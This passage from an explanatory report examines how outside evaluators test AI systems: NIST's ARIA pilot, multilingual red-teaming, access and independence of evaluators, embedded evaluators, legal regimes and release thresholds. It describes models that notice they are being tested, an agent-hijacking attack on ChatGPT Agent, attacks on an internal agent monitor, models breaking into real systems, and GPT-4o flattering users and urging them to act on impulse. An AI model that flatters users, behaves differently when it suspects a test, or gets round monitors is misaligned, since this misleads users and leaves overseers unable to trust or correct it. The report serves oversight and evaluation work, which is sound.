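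Much of the evidence at the interaction level comes from universities, including the Oxford-led medical study. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), 118 people in India and the United States used AI writing assistants. The assistants helped the Americans more and pushed participants' writing towards Western styles. A company that measured only average user satisfaction could miss both effects.

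At the system level, the US Census Bureau and university economists have studied young workers' employment, but their results appeared years after ChatGPT's release. Developers could make such studies more precise by telling researchers when and where people started using their products.

Political priorities can also limit what government evaluators do. NIST's presentation lists instructions from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, including one to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. The plan also calls for tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's talking points, and CAISI has already reported that DeepSeek's models do. Universities and civil-society groups can study subjects that a government leaves out, but they need other funding to do so.

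### NIST's attempt to combine the methods

NIST has tried combining several kinds of test in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. It wanted to study models and people together instead of the model alone. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

The applications carried out harmless tasks that stood in for more serious risks. One was to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, in place of protecting private or dangerous information. The others were to plan meals around a person's dietary needs and to plan travel without inventing places or routes. An application could also fail by being too cautious, for example by refusing to give harmless information about a series.

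NIST tested the applications in three ways. In the model tests, it sent prompts written in advance, such as a request for hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease. In red-teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field tests, people used them for their own purposes and then answered questions about the experience, including whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

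Annotators assessed 508 conversations. They often could not tell whether an application had broken its rules, even for such simple tasks. In an early set of 741 judgements on this question, they could not decide in 111 cases (15%).

NIST combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The table shows the scores for three of the applications.

| Test | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
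|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field tests | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST (2025) warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task. But a single application's scores can depend heavily on the choice of test. An evaluator who ran only the model tests would have worried most about the meal planner and much less about the television guide, which looked riskiest when ordinary people used it.

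Part of the difference comes from the scoring method. The field score averages the annotators' judgements with the users' own ratings, while the model tests had no users. However, a difference remains when only the annotators' judgements count. The meal planner's score then falls from 6.30 in the model tests to 3.56 in the field tests, while the television guide's rises from 2.29 to 3.58. The scripted prompts may have made the meal planner's task unusually hard by combining allergies, a small budget and a request for nearly raw meat.

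Each overall score equals the application's worst result, so a good result in one test cannot cancel a bad one in another. Averaging the three tests would have lowered the meal planner's score from 6.30 to 4.16. In the field tests, users rated the meal planner's risk at 2.03, compared with the annotators' 3.56. Someone with an allergy might be happy with a recipe without noticing that it contains a dangerous ingredient, so evaluators need ratings from both users and annotators.

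The scores are not precise enough to rank products. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), who explain the scoring method in *Branching Out*, consider it better suited to describing a model than to comparing models until they have better ways to express uncertainty. ARIA also did not test effects on society, because its three kinds of test cover only the model and interaction levels.

ARIA continues, but it now seems to focus on helping organisations run their own tests. In its March presentation, NIST described ARIA's purpose as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their systems, and in September 2026 it published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*. More deployers could use the method this way than if NIST tested every product itself, but the results would not be independent because each company would be testing its own product.

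### Why outsiders may find different harms

Outside evaluators may also notice harms that the developer never thought to test for. Gaikwad (2026) makes this argument in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, responding to studies in which automated red-teaming found more weaknesses than people did, at lower cost. Those studies used benchmarks with a fixed list of harms. A program can search for the listed harms faster than a person, but Gaikwad argues that it cannot detect when the list is incomplete.

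The teams that write such lists mostly work in English and have American or British law and institutions in mind. Gaikwad therefore expects the harms they miss to be concentrated in other languages and countries, and calls this a "threat-model coverage gap". Closing it requires evaluators who know the places where people will use the system.

He supports the argument with examples from two older fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged security systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993, the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment or human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a computer's operations or measuring how much current it drew.

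In the medical example, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Even well-run trials therefore left doctors with little evidence about how the drugs affected women. This case supports broader testing, but it is weaker evidence for using outside evaluators, because the regulator reversed its own policy.

Gaikwad also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with 75 prompts from a safety benchmark. He used software to translate the prompts into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and another model to judge the replies. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 of its 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe, with between five and eight in each language.

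This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Gaikwad's statistical test gives a probability of about 0.1% for a result this extreme if the true rates were equal. The test treats the 375 replies as independent, although they come from five translations of the same 75 prompts, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. A comparison of Swahili with English avoids this problem. The model gave an unsafe reply to eight prompts only in Swahili and to none only in English. If neither language were riskier, all eight would fall on the Swahili side with a probability of

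0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%

The grader could still have made more mistakes in some languages than in others. For example, no Yoruba speaker checked the unsafe Yoruba replies. Poor translations may also have changed the meaning of the prompts. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so Gaikwad had to leave out another 25 prompts, about copyright, where this lack of skill could be mistaken for better behaviour.

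The experiment shows that English-only testing can miss unsafe replies. It doesn't show that outsiders find harms missing from the developer's list, because every prompt came from an existing English-language list that a developer could have translated just as easily. Researchers could test the claim about outsiders by having an automated attacker and people from several countries examine the same model, then comparing how many unlisted harms each finds. Gaikwad accepts that his argument would fail if the automated attacker did equally well.

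Other research that he cites comes closer to supporting the claim. 155 African experts wrote the queries for a benchmark called UbuntuGuard, and the results showed that English-centred tests overstated models' safety in other languages. Until someone runs the direct comparison, it is sensible to use both methods. People who know a community can add harms to the list, and automated tests can then search for them thoroughly.

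Gaikwad agrees that fixing such harms once users report them helps, but points out that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. Even a developer that quickly fixes reported faults may therefore never learn of a harm that affects only Yoruba speakers.

### Objections to sharing the work

Sharing responsibility for testing could mean that nobody takes it, because a provider and the company that adapted its model can blame each other. To prevent this, the parties should make one organisation responsible for each test and record whether it has run the test. The tutoring company should check this record before launch, when it can still delay the product if a result is missing. Others can add their own tests, but the named organisation should still run the ones assigned to it.

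A small company may have little power to make a large provider share its test results. If the provider refuses, the company has to run the missing tests itself, choose another model, or limit what the product does. Each option costs money, but launching without the tests passes the risk to students who did not agree to it.

Another objection is that many deployers lack the skill to evaluate AI assistants. A small tutoring company may not employ a statistician or anyone who has run an experiment. But leaving all the testing to the developer would not solve the problem because, as *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* notes, developers of general models often don't know enough about how people will use them.

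Deployers can get help designing tests from NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in draft in August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for organisations to design tests for their own needs. Some companies will still lack the necessary staff and will have to pay an outside evaluator.

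Even a small study can reveal common problems. If a fault affects one student in ten, the chance that a random sample of 30 students includes nobody affected is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

The company would therefore have about a 96% chance of including at least one affected student, though its staff would still have to notice the fault. If the fault affected one student in 1,000, the chance would be 3%. Small companies can reasonably look for common faults themselves, but they need the provider or a specialist to search for rare and serious ones.

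Third parties also tend to test popular models, as the number of published results for Google's models shows. This is partly sensible, because a fault in a popular model can affect more people. Tests of such a model also provide some information about products built on it, as long as the deployer checks the effects of its own changes. But a specialised tutor with only a few thousand users could still give all of them bad advice.

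Voluntary programmes cannot fully correct this imbalance. Companies chose whether to submit their products to ARIA and the 2024 red-teaming exercise, so those that expected poor results could stay away. Funders could instead pay evaluators to test a random sample of the products that schools or hospitals use. They could also support tests that are cheap to repeat, such as Gaikwad's experiment, which took about two hours on one personal computer. A school authority that plans to buy an AI tutor could run a similar test in the languages its students speak and have fluent speakers check the replies.

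## Access, independence and legal duties

A school authority considering an AI tutor can try it as any customer could. It can't find out whether filters are hiding a dangerous ability in the model, or whether the provider's staff knew of a fault and released the model anyway. Outsiders can answer those questions only if the provider gives them access, and the provider can attach conditions to that access.

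### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use it as a customer would | Which faults users can run into | What the model could do without its filters |
| Model with safeguards off | Ask directly for dangerous help | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | How the developer trained and tested it |
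| Internal documents and logs | Compare the developer's claims with its evidence | Whether the evidence supports the claims | Whether the developer left evidence out |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Retrain the model and examine its internal activity | Whether the model has hidden abilities or recognises tests | What the developer's staff know and do |
| Staff and internal systems | Interview people and investigate incidents | Whether the company follows its own rules | How the product affects users and society |

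The public product is the best thing to test to learn what users will experience. The journalists who rated assistants' news answers needed no other access. But if an evaluator asks an assistant for help with a weapon 1,000 times and gets it once, the model may be capable of little help, or it may be capable of a lot and have a filter that stops almost every attempt. Anyone who bypassed the filter would get far more help from the second model.

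The evaluator needs the model with its safeguards off to tell these cases apart. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as a primary way to detect evaluation awareness. Evaluators who see only the final answers are less likely to notice that the model suspected a test.

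Evaluators can also conclude too much from limited access. In 2023, METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats a statement from that time that judging GPT-4 reliably would require testing the final version and letting the evaluators train it further. METR therefore does not want people to call that work an audit.

Time can matter as much as access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team first thought that attackers could not exploit them, and would have reported this if it had stopped there. After more work, the team combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking AI agents and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack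 could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites.

Internal documents let an outsider check the developer's reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic had relied on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how its staff used its models. METR judged whether this evidence supported Anthropic's main claims, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report. Checking a developer's case takes less work than building an independent one, but makes it easier to miss something.

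One kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. Anyone can download the weights of some models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and retrain the models or study their internal activity. But outsiders cannot learn from the weights what DeepSeek's staff noticed during training. A person working inside a company can test systems that exist only there. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

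In 2026, badly configured tests allowed AI models to break into real organisations' systems, so outside testing needs its own safety rules. Attackers can also target evaluators who hold unreleased models or confidential documents. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although the key worked only for public models.

### What can compromise an evaluator

An evaluator who depends on the developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic is paying for its first embedded evaluator, one who works inside the company, and chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant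 business with the companies they assess. Even if everyone at Faculty is honest, Accenture could lose more than the evaluation fee over a harsh report.

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for such work, though it accepts free access to models. It can afford to because donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Evaluators without donors could instead draw on a common fund that every developer pays into. An independent board would choose and pay the evaluators, so a developer that disliked a report could not end the evaluator's contract.

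Pooled funding would not remove evaluators' dependence on companies for access. Several companies let METR examine their internal risks for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between them. According to a reader's summary of one footnote, the companies could leave at any time without an announcement, and METR avoided some unflattering claims to protect its working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what evaluators and the public should learn. If the companies had been legally required to take part, METR would have had less reason to be tactful.

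Control over publication is a more direct threat. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that lets a company block publication of confidential information. It also reports that, as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

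Companies have secrets to protect, and an evaluator could pass them to a competitor. But a detail about how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the explanation for a dangerous behaviour. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed.

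How much a reader can learn from a clean report depends on which changes the developer can make. Suppose evaluators review 100 models, 50 of which have a serious fault, and find 40 of the faults with no false alarms.

| Developer's power | Clean reports | Faulty models among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 (17%) |
| Can block a whole report | 60 | 10 (17%) |
| Can secretly remove a finding | 100 | 50 (50%) |

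If developers can secretly remove findings, a model with a clean report is as likely to be faulty as any other. If they can only block whole reports, the remaining reports are as reliable as before, but the 40 models with known faults look like models nobody has reviewed. Evaluators can prevent this confusion by announcing each review when it starts. They also need the right to say where the developer has removed something and how that affects their conclusions.

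A company can also limit a review by keeping it short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack at first had only two days on site, later extended to six. The researchers had access to more records than they could read in that time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers.

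Researchers who test a public product without the company's permission may break the terms of use by trying to get harmful output, so the company could close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a company's commitment not to do either if the researchers act in good faith, protect users' data and report dangerous findings responsibly. It would especially help university groups, which may not be able to afford even a lawsuit they would win. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation.

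Safe harbours let more people test AI assistants, and accreditation would check whether those people are competent. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, want formal accreditation for evaluators and rules against conflicts of interest. They also want accredited evaluators to have expertise in psychology and medicine, because a security specialist may not recognise how a child or a confused older person would understand a reply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so accreditation could help her business by keeping out cheaper competitors.

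AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. Another California bill introduced that year, SB 813, proposed letting the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI systems. In the original version of SB 813, certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have had to check the certifiers' work closely.

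### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

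METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier receive less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the weakest publication rights even though it is reviewing one of the most dangerous subjects, but Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights later.

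UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to let METR stay, whereas a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

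| Evaluator | Task | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models might secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
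| Goodfire | Study the models' internal activity to find and correct faults in training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects seriously investigate questions that outsiders could not study through the public product. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and discussions with staff among the resources OpenAI may provide. But the access falls short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot use the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

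Apollo's terms also restrict its use of interviews. If an employee says a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. The rule protects OpenAI from one person's mistake, but it also gives the company some control over evidence against it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

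Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to speak. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had criticised the new terms, and thezvi thinks the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Mother Jones also criticised OpenAI's control over the process, but the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

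### What accords and laws require

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Under its four layers, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work.

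Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or test method. Each company can therefore choose its own, at least until the signatories settle on shared standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with a June order in which Trump set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release. The law firm sees the accord as a move towards companies policing themselves.

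The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but the Act's duties apply either way.

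Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to use qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find any. They also agree to give outside researchers free access to released models for further testing, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules. This safe harbour covers only research on the severe risks that the chapter addresses. The code calls for adequate access but doesn't define exactly what that means, so developers and evaluators can still disagree about how much is enough.

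The table compares the arrangements that were in operation by November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who is evaluated | By whom | Level | Who sees the results | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | METR, with SecureBio and Faculty in more limited roles | Model, and the company's safety practices | Anthropic, and the public after any redactions | Anthropic decides |
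| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Model and safeguards | OpenAI, and the public in part | OpenAI decides |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal teams and an outside auditor or evaluator | Model and internal controls | A committee of the company's board | The committee must ensure the company fixes the problem, but there is no legal penalty |
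| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Mainly model | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | The European Commission can demand changes, restrict the model or impose a fine |

The maximum fine under the EU rules for these models is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. The arrangements in the other three rows include no fines, but companies taking part in them must still obey other laws. In November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general described as about 80 incidents in all.

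Illinois plans to require yearly independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer may release several models between audits, so auditors will need to check how the company tests every model, as well as the results for the newest one.

### Do any of the rules cover users and society?

Most of these arrangements concern what a model can do and whether its developer can control it. The White House accord singles out cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. METR's proposals for outside assessments cover the alignment of models, the control of agents inside AI companies and the automation of AI research. None of this requires anyone to study whether patients make better decisions with an assistant, or whether teenagers come to depend on one.

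Even METR's "employee-level access" at Anthropic is poorly suited to these questions, because it excludes customer data, for good privacy reasons. It gives access to the work of employees who study models. A researcher who studies users would need other access, such as anonymised records of use and permission to contact volunteers.

The EU's code comes closest to covering interaction-level evaluation. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must always consider, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code lists studies of human uplift among the possible methods, but a developer could choose others, so the code does not always require an experiment with people.

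At the system level, the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as grading students or selecting job applicants. Public bodies and some companies will have to assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. This resembles an impact assessment, but they won't have to measure the effects afterwards. Developers will have to monitor high-risk systems after release. The EU has postponed these rules for most such uses until December 2027.

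None of the arrangements in the table clearly requires experiments with users or measurements of effects on society. Better access to the model would also not reveal how developers treat their data labellers, so *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* calls for policies that make developers disclose such information.

### What drug and car safety agencies added

American drug and car safety agencies can compel companies to act, and can fund studies that no single researcher could afford. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of Harvey Wiley, a government chemist whose bureau later became the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the early 1900s, he spent several years feeding suspect food additives to volunteers known as the "Poison Squad", research that preservative makers had little reason to fund.

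Drug safety rules became stricter after disasters. In 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year, Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Until then, the government could usually act only after a dangerous drug was on sale.

Car safety followed a similar path. In 1966, after a campaign by Ralph Nader and others, Congress passed a law that led to the creation of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. By the early 1980s, the agency's monitoring had resulted in the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres. It later estimated that vehicle safety features saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The agency can't take credit for all of them, because the count starts before it existed and carmakers might have adopted some of the features anyway.

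US carmakers certify that their own cars meet the standards, but the agency buys cars from ordinary dealers and tests them, so the manufacturer can't prepare a special car for the test. An AI agency could do the same by opening ordinary customer accounts. It would then be testing the version that people use, and it wouldn't need the developer's cooperation. The agency would still need special access to look for dangerous abilities that the filters hide.

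Regulators also changed their idea of what a safe car was. Early efforts aimed to reduce drivers' mistakes through education, licences and laws against drunk driving. When deaths kept rising, regulators turned to how well the car protected the people inside it. In Europe, the standard later included protecting pedestrians and cyclists. Rules for AI assistants could widen similarly, from the model to its users and then to people who have never used it.

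Agencies can also act on reports from the public. Reports to a US database revealed a risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, highest in males aged 12 to 17. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted their dosage advice for that group.

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of uses, so an agency could check only specific claims, such as that a tutor improves exam results. The agency would also need a substantial budget. In 2022, one run of Stanford's HELM benchmark on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies let the researchers use their models for free.

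### When audits become ritual

Critics of auditing argue that it can produce certificates without making anything safer. An auditor might confirm that a tutoring company has a written policy on students' dependence, a named person in charge and a record of staff training, but never check whether any student has become dependent. The school would learn almost nothing from such an audit, even though everyone involved had done their job.

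The developer's choice of questions can also limit what an evaluation finds. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as ways to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for claims about safety. That is useful, but an evaluator who checks only the company's claims may miss a harm the company never mentioned. Evaluators should have part of the budget and time for their own questions.

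Williams and Scurrell propose a measure of how much an audit covers. They divide users into six stages of life and list the main risks at each stage. An evaluator would then report the share of these risks that have a test, a baseline for comparison and a threshold for action. This would expose a company that had tested its assistant only on adults. But a company could still reach 100% with a poor test for every risk, so someone would also have to judge the quality of the tests.

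An auditor or regulator can also be captured, meaning that it starts to serve the companies it is supposed to check. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from its other work for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required lead auditors to rotate. The act also set up a board, funded by fees on listed companies, to inspect audit firms. A similar rule against conflicts of interest in AI evaluation could prevent Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while the two companies ran a joint business.

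Public regulators can also rely on the companies they oversee. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, although Williams and Scurrell present aviation as an industry that does not accept manufacturers' assurances about their own products. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Strict rules can also leave gaps. A study that Williams and Scurrell cite found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

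Rotating evaluators makes it harder for them to grow too close to a company, but those who leave take their knowledge of its systems with them. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Replacing some members of a team each year would be more practical than replacing the whole organisation.

Accreditors could keep audits from becoming a formality by testing the auditors. Medical laboratories already take such tests, analysing samples whose contents only the organiser knows. An AI accreditor could train several faults into a model, mix it with sound models and ask each evaluator to report any faults it finds. One fault might appear only in Swahili, and another only after a week of conversations with the same user. An evaluator that certified the faulty model would lose its accreditation until it improved its methods.

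## Release decisions, monitoring and incident reports

An evaluator who finds a fault in an assistant usually can't fix it. The developer has to decide whether to delay the release, add safeguards or accept the risk. The developer also has to keep looking for faults after release.

### Setting thresholds before the test

A threshold is a level on a measurement, together with what the developer will do if a system crosses it. For example, a developer might decide not to release a medical assistant that misses more than 1% of emergencies in a test. Without a set consequence, a bad score may change nothing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), until spring 2025 the company used its tests of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

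Some thresholds trigger stronger safeguards instead of stopping a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous abilities, with "Critical" above "High". In August 2026, the company found that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, stating that the model met the Critical level and had the company's strongest safeguards yet (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

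OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had the dangerous ability, and this choice about the burden of proof can determine whether a model is released. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate and a model fails 6 of 1,000 trials. The measured rate is 0.6%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.2%. A developer that releases a model unless testing shows the rate is above the limit would release this one, while a developer that first requires evidence that the rate is below the limit would keep testing. If the rate stayed at 0.6% over 3,000 trials, the upper bound would fall to about 0.9%, and both developers would release the model.

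OpenAI sets most of these thresholds itself. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Legal thresholds can differ from OpenAI's own. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

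A company knows its tests well and can revise a threshold quickly, but it also loses money when a model fails them. Outside experts can correct for part of this conflict of interest. A doctor can explain what happens to patients when an assistant misses an emergency, and a statistician can work out how many trials the test needs. Neither has any special authority to decide how many missed emergencies are acceptable in return for faster advice for everyone else. Because that decision affects who bears a risk, Weidinger and colleagues wanted thresholds to come from a legitimate source, such as a democratic institution.

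Public bodies could set thresholds for the most serious harms and leave companies to propose the rest, because they could not set one for every behaviour of a product that changes every few weeks. If a company published its thresholds before running the tests, outsiders could object in time, and they would notice if the company lowered a threshold after seeing the score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

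In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI combined several changes, including better use of memory and of users' feedback, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was the company's own early assessment, and it did not measure how much each change contributed.

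The company then checked the combined model in several ways before release.

| Check | What it showed | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, which run the model on stored prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour | None of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy |
| A/B tests, which compare two versions with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The measures of approval and use could not separate helpful answers from flattering ones |
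| Expert testers, who talked to the model at length | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |

OpenAI's safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users and largely did not cover sycophancy toward well-meaning users. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but the company had not made that work part of its release process.

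The managers chose to trust the good numbers over the testers' vague unease, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a particularly weak check because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up feedback and then used the same kind of feedback to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,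 so even a fault lasting less than a week could reach a very large number of people.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly or when A/B tests looked good. It planned an extra trial for some updates, in which volunteers would use the model and comment before release. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback in training.

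The case is good evidence that OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy, but weaker evidence that managers should always follow testers' instincts. Experienced testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that prove harmless, and OpenAI's accounts give no count of these false alarms. A developer can investigate a vague complaint by asking the tester for a few examples and running the old and new versions on similar prompts. If the new version agrees with bad plans twice as often, managers can weigh that measurement against the A/B test results.

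### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found faults in the model's behaviour. The company had planned to offer the model in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

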